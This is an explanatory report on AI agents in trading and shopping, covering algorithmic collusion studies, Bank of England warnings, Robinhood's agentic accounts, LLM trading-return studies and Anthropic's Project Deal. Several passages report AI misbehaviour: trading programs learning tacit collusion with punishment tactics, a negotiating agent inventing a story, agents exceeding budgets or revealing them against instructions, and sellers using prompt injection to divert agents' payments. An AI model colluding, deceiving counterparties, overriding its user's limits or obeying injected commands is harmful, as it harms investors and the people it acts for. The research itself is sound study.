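Trading systems might also learn to compete less aggressively with each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested this in a simulated market. A few traders receive early information about what an asset is worth. Each could immediately place a large order, but large orders move the price towards the true value and reduce the profit for all of them. If they all trade a little less, they earn more together, much as a cartel does by restricting output.

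The traders in the simulation were reinforcement-learning programs. Each tried orders of various sizes, kept a running estimate of how profitable each size was in a given situation, and gradually came to favour the most profitable ones. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. After a very large number of rounds, they still earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happened.

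When there is little random trading by others, the price shows whether somebody has traded too aggressively. The programs learned to respond to such a price by trading aggressively themselves for a while, a punishment that wiped out the gain from trading aggressively first. Each program then earned the most by holding back.

When random trading is heavy, the price contains little information. A program sometimes tries a large order, loses money through bad luck and lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are. It then seldom tries them again, so it never discovers the mistake. Lucky results mislead it only briefly, because it repeats whatever looked profitable and soon finds out that it isn't. Programs with this same flaw all drift towards small orders.

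In either case, the informed traders gain, while other investors face less liquid markets and less informative prices. Competition law in the US and the EU mostly targets agreements, or at least contact between rivals, and here there is neither. The shared learning error is especially difficult for regulators because the code doesn't even contain a threat.

The simulation shows that such coordination is possible, but not that it happens in real markets. Its programs learned in an unchanging market with only a few rivals. Real markets change constantly, and a newcomer who trades aggressively can take the profit that the others forgo. A trading agent built on a language model also reasons differently from these simple learners. It might find the cooperative strategy sooner because its training data includes text about cartels, or it might follow an instruction not to collude.

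### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has been among the most outspoken regulators on these risks, and its warnings have grown stronger. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, thought that trading systems based on neural networks could make markets more alike and less resilient, or could learn that amplifying a shock is profitable, according to the summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024). For example, a system that has bet on a falling price profits if its own sales frighten others into selling. An agent that can also post online has more ways to frighten them. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* adds Hall's warning that heads of trading would be held responsible for anything that went wrong.

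In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in April 2026, saying it was running simulations and would test for herding among AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

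Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in June. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that financial rules in general "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. Breeden accepted that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but thought this could change quickly. Regulators would then have to ask whether anybody can observe and contain what the agents do together, as well as whether each firm manages its own models well.

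To find out what makes agents herd, the Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Their Project Logos has agents based on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Breeden also listed possible remedies to study. Developers could include public-policy goals in the agents' objectives, or authorities could have a kill switch that limits or stops trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

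A market-wide switch would go further than the one EU rules already require, which stops a single firm. It would also go beyond existing circuit breakers, which don't depend on the cause of a fall. US exchanges, for instance, pause all share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. To use a switch for faulty AI, somebody would have to work out within minutes that AI was the cause, and ideally which orders came from it. Stopping the market also causes harm, because people who urgently need cash can't sell, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes. The Bank has not yet proposed a rule.

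By November, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Liquidity is at risk because market makers' agents could all withdraw their quotes at the same alarming signal. Each firm would avoid a loss, but investors would find nobody to trade with.

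The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) notes that agents have become more sophisticated and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control them, individually and in groups. Even so, the Financial Policy Committee considers their use in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wants safeguards to grow along with the authority firms give their agents.

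### How close agentic trading is

A survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, gives some idea of how much authority that is. Business Quarter reports these results from October 2026:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
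| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

The systems in the first row are tools, whatever the firms call them. The figures cover all of finance, so an agent that sorts insurance claims counts the same as one that trades. They fit Breeden's description of an industry that has begun to let AI act but keeps it under close control.

St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, reports that traders believe the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but both reasons have substance. Knight's losses in 45 minutes show how much a rogue program can cost its owner. And a fund that wants to sell a very large holding may prefer to call a dealer it trusts, because an order that size in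 a public order book would move the price against it.

Neither reason applies equally to all trading. Relationships matter for large or rarely traded holdings, but hardly at all when an order for 1,000 shares is matched with an anonymous quote. Fear of a rogue agent should most deter firms that have a lot of capital and a licence to lose. It may deter individual investors less, and the American broker Robinhood has already opened its customers' accounts to AI agents.

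## Robinhood's opening of retail accounts to AI agents

On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood, best known for commission-free share trading on a phone, began letting customers connect AI agents to buy and sell shares on their behalf. High-frequency trading firms write and test their own programs and employ people to watch them, whereas a Robinhood customer needs only some money and a chatbot. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offers a similar product, Coinbase for Agents.

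### From a chatbot to a share order

The launch statement by Robinhood (2026) and the broker's help pages describe roughly these steps:

1. The customer picks an outside AI product, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, and gives it the address of Robinhood's server. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models operate other software.
2. The customer logs in on a desktop computer and opens an "agentic" account, separate from their other investments.
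3. The customer moves money into it. The agent can trade only in this account, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.
4. The customer tells the agent what to do in ordinary language, for example to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls 2% in a day.
5. The agent looks up prices, can simulate an order to see any warnings, and then places the order. Robinhood sends the customer a notification of every trade.
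6. If the customer wants to stop, a button in the app disconnects the agent.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

Robinhood later added agents that run inside its app, so customers no longer need an outside product. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that customers choose a model and that trade approvals are on by default, so the in-app version starts as a tool and becomes an agent when the customer switches approvals off. The page lists continuous and scheduled trading as "coming soon". At launch, agents could trade only shares, but the comparison site Finder now also lists options and cryptocurrency.

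On the third-quarter earnings call in October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said customers had more than $250 million in agentic accounts, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call. Robinhood's platform held $396 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026), so agentic accounts held about 6 cents of every $100. Tenev stressed that the accounts start empty, so customers had deliberately moved that money, and said use was accelerating. The $250 million figure doesn't show how many customers let their agents trade without approval.

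### What the broker earns

Robinhood charges no commission on share trades, but market makers pay it to send them customers' orders to fill. Transactions of all kinds brought in $867 million in the third quarter, about 61% of total revenue. Robinhood therefore benefits when customers trade more, whether or not they trade well.

Suppose a customer gives an agent $10,000, and every week the agent sells half of the portfolio and buys other shares with the proceeds. It then trades $10,000 a week, or $520,000 a year. Let the broker earn 1 cent per $100 traded, and let the spread and other trading costs take 5 cents per $100 from the customer. These rates are invented, and the sums ignore changes in the size of the account. In a year when the market rises 8%, the results are:

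| Agent's picks, before costs | Customer's gain after costs | Broker's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points better than the market | $1,040 | $52 |
| Same as the market | $540 | $52 |
| 5 points worse than the market | $40 | $52 |

A customer who instead adjusts a tenth of the portfolio's value four times a year trades $4,000, which costs the customer $2 and earns the broker 40 cents. An agent makes frequent trading much easier because the customer no longer has to spend an evening choosing shares.

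Robinhood still has reason to keep its customers from losing everything, because it also earns interest and subscription fees, and a customer with an empty account stops trading. Agents' share trading also brings in little revenue for now. If all $250 million were traded as quickly as in the example, the broker would earn about $1.3 million a year. Options may matter more, since they brought in $399 million in the third quarter, compared with $121 million from shares. Market makers get more orders, and AI companies may sell more subscriptions. Whether customers gain depends largely on how well the agents invest.

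### Market exposure and stock-picking skill

An agent that makes 12% in a year when the market makes 15% hasn't shown that it can pick shares. Nor has one that loses 9% when the market loses 18%, because it may simply have kept half of its money in cash. Economists separate these effects by splitting a return into parts:

Return above cash = α + β × (market's return above cash) + style returns

Beta (β) measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. It is about 0.5 for a portfolio split equally between a broad index fund and cash. Style returns come from favouring a whole category of shares, such as growth companies or recent winners. Alpha (α) is the return left after subtracting the market and style contributions, and is the usual measure of skill at choosing individual shares. Suppose the market beats cash by 10 points, β is 0.6 and styles add 1 point. An agent that beats cash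 by 7.5 points then has an alpha of 0.5 points.

The distinction matters to customers because an index fund provides market exposure very cheaply. An agent that trades every week has to earn enough alpha to cover its extra costs, or save the customer enough work to justify them.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six language models on three past periods of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the long fall of 2022 and the rise from January to November 2026. Each agent started with a simulated $100,000 and chose among 56 large companies every fifth trading day. It saw only news published before each decision. In some runs, Wang hid the companies' names and the dates because a model may have memorized what happened next. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without any data, how shares had moved during parts of 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of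 0.69 with the real movements.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to investment styles explained 78% of what the median run earned. Prices are so noisy over a year that a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% to reach significance, so the average across runs is more informative. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any general skill was probably small.

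Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day, and the agents did no better than chance. The shares they sold beat an S&P 500 fund by 0.32% on average over the next five days. In 2020 they sold as the market fell and were slow to buy back, a mistake for which human investors are notorious. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

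The agents were better at following rules. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its share in stocks by about 30 percentage points, with reductions in all six paired tests. A customer may therefore get more from an agent that carries out a plan, such as keeping a portfolio at a fixed mix, than from one told to pick winning investments. Ordinary software can do some of this, but it can't turn a loosely worded request into a plan.

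Good returns can hide poor stock-picking. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, had ten models from ten companies trade the shares in China's CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. The models saw prices but no news, with names and dates disguised. The index rose 36.9%, and five of the ten beat it. The best, Qwen3.6-Plus, made 85.3% in its median run.

Zhu and colleagues then split the returns, averaged over repeated runs, as follows:

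| Model | General rise in shares | Styles | Stock-picking | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

The figures are percentage points. Nine of the ten models had a negative stock-picking component, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, was barely above zero. A customer of Qwen3.6-Plus would still have been much richer, and wouldn't have cared whether the money came from stock picking. But the models tended to buy volatile shares that had recently risen, which can be expensive when the market turns.

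Both studies have limits as evidence about today's agents. Wang tested small and mid-size models, and developers have since released stronger systems than any in either test. The agents also could not spend days reading company accounts, where a language model might have its best chance against a conventional trading program. Even so, anyone who promises that an agent will beat the market still has to prove it.

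### What happened when users set up their own agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) records two fleets of agents whose users chose the settings and wrote the strategies. It can therefore show what people ask their agents to do, which a historical simulation can't. The group that published the study also built both platforms, so it had little reason to exaggerate the losses.

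In the memecoin fleet, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 "vaults", each managed by an agent. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens that usually have no business behind them. Every agent used the same Qwen model and decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. Only 16.2% of the vaults ended in profit, and the median vault lost more than half of its starting value. Users still withdrew 92% of what they had deposited in total, which suggests that the larger vaults lost a much smaller share of their value.

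This was a very harsh test because buying and then selling a token cost about 4.6% (2.3% per trade), and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token. The agents also herded, with 1,544 of them buying the same token within one hour on 1 March.

From June to August 2026, the futures fleet had 91 to 117 agents active at a time. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that never expire and let a trader bet on an asset's price without owning it. Most accounts held $10,000 of pretend money but traded at live prices. By 26 July the fleet had lost $217,000, or $148,000 before fees. The simulation left out some real trading costs, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

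Barton and colleagues compared this fleet with human retail traders on the same exchange:

| | Agents | Human retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money (four days) | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Median time a position was open | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The comparison covers a few days in August, and the human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. Still, the gap in profitable accounts is too large to dismiss easily.

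Much of the damage came from leverage, which means trading with more than one's own stake. With fivefold leverage, a 1% fall in the price costs 5% of the stake. The agents' median leverage was five in both calm and volatile markets. When a loss gets too close to the whole stake, the exchange closes the position by force. The 3.2% of positions closed this way accounted for 74% of the gross losses. Requiring agents to state how far the price could move before a forced closure did not reduce the risk they took.

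In a replay of the trades, a mechanical rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, but the fleet would still not have made a profit. The choice of model seemed to matter little, since three frontier models made decisions of statistically indistinguishable quality in 416 recorded situations, although one cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest.

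The on-screen display mattered more. The platform listed the three assets that had risen most, and agents picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked, which wasn't on the list. A broker that makes such lists for agents can therefore influence what they buy, perhaps without intending to. Robinhood's in-app agents come with their own market scanner.

Memecoins and leveraged futures are much riskier than shares bought with a customer's own money, so these loss rates don't apply to a typical Robinhood account. But agents could ignore risk there too, especially as they move into options.

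### Why a good forecaster can lose money

These results are surprising given AI's record in forecasting. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison on questions from May to August, in which a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

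A forecasting contest rewards people for being right, whereas a market rewards them for being right when the price is wrong. Take an event contract that pays $1 if a regulator approves a merger. A buyer's expected profit is

q − m − c

where q is the true probability of approval, m is the price and c is the cost of trading. If an agent correctly estimates the probability at 70%, the price is 70 cents and trading costs 1 cent, the agent loses a cent on average. Its forecast is perfect, but everybody else already has it. A weaker forecaster who happens to know that the true probability is 75% would make 4 cents.

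The price is in effect a rival forecast, made by people and machines with money at stake. As more of them use the same AI models, the models' forecasts become part of the price and stop being an advantage. News also loses its value quickly. In the 2026 data, Wang found that an hour after a headline came out, there was no measurable price movement left to profit from. An agent that reads the news once a week is far too late, and even one that reads it every minute competes with machines that react in microseconds.

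Traders also have to decide how much to stake and when to stop, which a contest about probabilities doesn't test. In Barton and colleagues' fleet of futures-trading agents, 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in their first 24 hours. The agents failed to take the profit on almost half of those positions, which ended at a loss.

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* that general ability doesn't translate into profit either. They let models trade US shares and funds with a simulated $10,000 for seven weeks from November 2025. GPT-5 lost 1.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7%, while DeepSeek-V3, which scored lower on general tests, gained 14.2%. An S&P 500 fund gained about 4.3%. But seven weeks is a short test, and luck could explain much of the ranking, including DeepSeek-V3's win. In Wang's tests, two runs of the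 same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 points apart on average.

If forecasting skill pays anywhere, it may be in event contracts, which resemble Metaculus questions more closely than shares do. Some have few traders, so their prices may contain mistakes that an agent could find, but this would also limit how much money the agent could make from each one. Robinhood said at launch that it planned to let agents trade these contracts.

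### Who pays when an agent misreads an instruction

Suppose a customer has $10,000 in one company's shares and tells an agent to "cut this to 20%", meaning that $2,000 should remain. The agent sells 20% of the shares, leaving $8,000. If the price then falls 30%, the customer loses $2,400 instead of $600, so the misreading costs $1,800.

Robinhood tells customers in its launch disclosure that they "assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and it disclaims responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. It expects customers to monitor the account, but also warns that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve a dispute. This comparison is useful evidence, but it does not commit Robinhood to compensating the customer.

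The customer has few other ways to recover the loss. Whoever bought the shares on the exchange keeps them. The agent has no money and no legal duties. The AI company may have made the error, but consumer terms for AI products commonly limit the company's liability. If a human broker had misheard the instruction, the customer would normally have a claim against the broker's employer.

The customer is both the principal and the deployer, so *k*, the deployer's share of the loss, is close to 1. Robinhood earns money from the trade and bears almost none of the loss. Customers can't inspect or repair a language model, so their best protection is the separate account. If they don't trade with borrowed money, it limits their loss to what they put in.

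Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* set the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release. Pausing the agent stopped new instructions but didn't cancel orders Robinhood had already received, so it might not undo a mistake. The testers also accepted responsibility for any manipulative trading by the agent, whether or not they intended it. These terms didn't apply to customers, and a private contract can't determine what a regulator would have to prove. But the terms show that Robinhood had considered that an agent might break market rules without its user's knowledge.

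Agents can also misread instructions in ways that are hard to notice. Barton and colleagues found one that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted and was still citing the old text three weeks later. A customer who checked only the notifications would have seen ordinary trades.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such losses with customers who bring an outside agent. The customer chose the agent, wrote its instructions and keeps any profit, while Robinhood sees only part of what it does. A broker that had to insure every customer's agent would probably ban agents or charge a lot for them. The case is weaker for the in-app version, where Robinhood selects the available models, supplies the tools and sets the defaults. Robinhood could fix a recurring error for every customer at once, which no customer can do. Yet the disclaimer for the in-app product is almost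 identical to the one for outside agents.

FINRA raised several of these problems in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*. It warned that AI agents might act without human validation, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and reason in so many steps that their actions are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to record what agents do and how to restrict them. These suggestions concern brokers' own use of AI, so they fit an in-app agent better than a chatbot that a customer connects from outside.

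Brokers' existing duty to block orders that look like mistakes applies to both. Such checks should stop an agent from ordering a million shares instead of a hundred, but they won't catch a $2,000 sale that should have been $8,000, because nothing about the order looks wrong.

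## Anthropic's Project Deal and agents that buy and sell for people

A Robinhood customer's agent doesn't have to find a seller or inspect the goods, because every ordinary share in a company is the same and the price is on the screen. Someone who wants a used bicycle has to find a seller, check the brakes and negotiate a price. The time, effort and money this takes are called transaction costs. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that they help explain why companies exist. A firm employs an accountant partly because finding a new one and negotiating the fee for every job would cost too much.

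Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do much of this work at very low marginal cost, from learning prices and negotiating to checking that the other side does what it agreed to do. They expect people to use an agent when it makes a better decision than they would, or when it makes a similar or even slightly worse one with far less effort.

### When a kettle is worth searching for

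Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that shops charge between $20 and $30 for the same kettle, with every price in that range equally likely. Someone who checks only one shop can expect to pay $25. Checking n shops lowers the expected best price to 20 + 10/(n + 1) dollars. Each extra shop takes a person ten minutes, worth $5 at $30 an hour, while an agent can check one for 5 cents.

| Shops compared | Expected best price | Price plus a person's extra search | Price plus an agent's extra search |
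|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 2 | $23.33 | $28.33 | $23.38 |
| 5 | $21.67 | $41.67 | $21.87 |
| 13 | $20.71 | $80.71 | $21.31 |
| 50 | $20.20 | $265.20 | $22.65 |

A person should buy from the first shop, because checking one more costs $5 and saves only $1.67 on average. An agent should compare 13 shops, which leaves the buyer $3.69 better off. If the agent also finds the first shop, the buyer also saves nearly $5 worth of time. Delegating would then pay even if the agent chose a kettle worth $8 less to the buyer.

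Agents can also bargain for longer than people, who settle partly because they get tired of negotiating. An agent can keep dozens of negotiations open for months. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of starting to negotiate a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

A kettle is easy for an agent to buy because the buyer wants only a low price. A house seller mostly cares about the price and how soon the sale goes through, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things that are hard to put into words. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to adopt agents sooner where their preferences are simple.

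Sellers will also respond. If most buyers' agents compare 13 shops, a shop that charges $30 will have to cut its price or hide part of it, for instance in a delivery fee. The internet largely didn't eliminate price differences between shops, though many economists once predicted it would.

### Congestion

A message that costs almost nothing to send still takes time to read. Suppose a job is worth $5,000 more to each applicant than their next-best option. If an application takes an hour of the applicant's time, worth $30, applying is worthwhile when the chance of getting the job is above 0.6%. If an agent can apply for 5 cents, the threshold falls to 0.001%, so applying is worthwhile for almost anybody. If the employer spends $1 of staff time on each application, 50 applications cost it $50 and 5,000 cost it $5,000.

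This is an externality, since each applicant ignores the employer's time and the other applicants' chances. Shahidi and colleagues warn that such congestion can also make it harder to pick the right person. A carefully written cover letter used to be a sign that an applicant really wanted the job, but it no longer is if an agent can write a thousand of them. An agent that reads the letters would save the employer time, but the letters still wouldn't show who really wants the job.

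One remedy is to charge for sending. A fee of $1 per application would make applicants pay for the employer's time, although it would be hardest on people who have been out of work for months. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge for each page an AI system collects. Government offices that must read public comments can't easily charge people to submit them.

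### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week marketplace for 69 volunteers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on the company's Slack, and no human could intervene, even to approve a deal.

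Everybody had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

The average deal was worth about $22. Many technology workers in San Francisco earn that in less than half an hour, so the time they spent haggling in person could easily have been worth more than the item. Without agents, most of these items would probably have gone unsold. The experiment supports the theory where it is most plausible, in trades too small to justify a person's time. It doesn't show that agents bargain better than people, because Anthropic had no comparison group of employees negotiating for themselves.

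Some of the agents' mistakes were funny because little was at stake. One bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. Another, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with somebody's dog, made up a story about having just moved house. But if an agent made up the service history of a used car it was selling, its owner could face a claim for misrepresentation.

Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers who worked for an AI company, dealt only with colleagues and had $100 of their employer's money to spend. People dealing with strangers on a classified-ads site would have more reason to worry about fraud.

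### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic actually ran the market four times with the same people and goods, although only one run counted. In that run and one other, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everybody. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants didn't know about this. Anthropic estimates the following differences between the models:

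| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 points higher (not statistically significant) |

The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user 12% to 13% on a typical deal. In one case, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The estimated price gaps may be slightly too large, because Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals.

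People mostly failed to notice the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could easily be due to chance, but with so few people, a moderate preference for Opus could also have gone undetected. Ordinary customers have even less chance of spotting a bad agent, because they see only the deal they got, while these participants saw their results from all four runs side by side.

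Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the remaining effect was about $1 and not statistically significant. Paying for a better model therefore seems more likely to get a user better deals than writing tougher instructions.

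That is convenient for a company that sells models, and it could lead to a race like the one for faster data links in share trading. Once both sides pay for the stronger agent, most of its price advantage disappears. Opus's extra deals are different because a deal that wouldn't otherwise have happened can benefit both sides.

### Choosing among many offers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some sellers cheat, which the agents in Project Deal had no reason to do. Their simulated market, built at Microsoft, had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses and asked their agents questions. Those agents sent proposals, and the customer's agent paid for one.

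They measured success as

customer's gain = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice its average price, and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose a customer wants an $11 plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. An agent that gets this for $10 gains the customer $12. If it finds the plate for $9 at a restaurant without music, the customer loses $9.

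When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries, but the commercial models still beat a strategy of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring the other requirements.

Unlike in the kettle example, more choice made the results worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably worsened its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, and that didn't help either.

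Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that agents tend to accept the first proposal. Depending on the model and the market, agents did so 60% to 100% of the time, and they hardly ever chose the third. This costs the customer nothing if the offers are equally good. But a seller who knows about this tendency can gain more by answering quickly than by lowering the price. If the agent in the kettle example buys from the first shop that replies, it pays $25 on average, the same as a person who doesn't search.

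The order of the search results mattered much less. Frontier models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position on the list, although the small Qwen3-4B picked the business listed last 57% to 67% of the time.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents by putting fake awards or invented reviews in their descriptions, or by warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding a command in text that an AI will read, here an order to choose a particular restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the cheating business. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored the fake awards and reviews, but the strongest injection won the cheating restaurant an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments.

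Shahidi and colleagues think one-sided advertising and other sales tricks may sway agents much less than they sway people. These results support that for the best models, but they also show that an agent can fall for a trick that no person would. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Cheaters will presumably improve too, and the simulated cheaters didn't adapt to the agents they were trying to fool.

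### Bargaining with the weaker agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied only bargaining. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller of real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost and only the buyer received the budget, which ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The agents exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds.

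To measure what a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that every pair of models had completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model:

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Change in average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
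| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Using a weak agent therefore hurt sellers much more than buyers. The losses are percentages of the price, so the percentage effect on profit can be far larger. A dealer who buys a motorcycle for $8,000 and would normally sell it for $10,000 makes $2,000. If a weak agent sells it for 14% less, the dealer makes $600, a fall of 70%. The average price in the comparison was above $1.2 million for every pair, so the changes in the last column mainly reflect home sales. The results for a typical phone purchase might be different.

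In Project Deal, buyers with the weaker model lost about as much as sellers with it. Used ping-pong balls, for example, have no official retail price, and without one to start from, a buyer's agent running on a weaker model may be easier to persuade to pay more.

The agents also broke explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 3% or less for the strongest models. This never happened when the budget was at least the retail price, only when the customer had too little money for the purchase and the agent should have declined to buy. A prepaid card with a fixed balance would prevent this kind of error whatever the model does.

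Customers with large budgets had a different problem, which was that some agents paid more than the retail price, often after revealing their budget, against instructions, to a seller who asked. Discounts were also almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap is automatic, because an agent with a very low budget can only buy at a large discount. Even so, users would be sensible not to tell their agents how much they can afford.

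All of these models are old, and the ones that were strong then would now count as weak. The gap between models matters more than their absolute level, and it may not close. Among Qwen models of six sizes, the larger ones generally got better deals in both roles. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who use a small model on their phone to bargain with a merchant's large one. Shahidi and colleagues point out that software, unlike a star negotiator's time, costs almost nothing to copy, so good agents could become cheap for everyone. But if an agent bargains better when it uses more computing power, the side with more money can still buy an advantage.

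### Amazon's fight with Perplexity

An agent can compare only the shops that give it access. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the customer takes from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform provides. The platform's agent needs little setup and has better data about the products. But it may steer customers towards whatever suits the platform, which has no reason to have it point out a rival's lower prices.

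Amazon put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar in May 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports. The assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, can use a customer's Amazon account to find and order products. It takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

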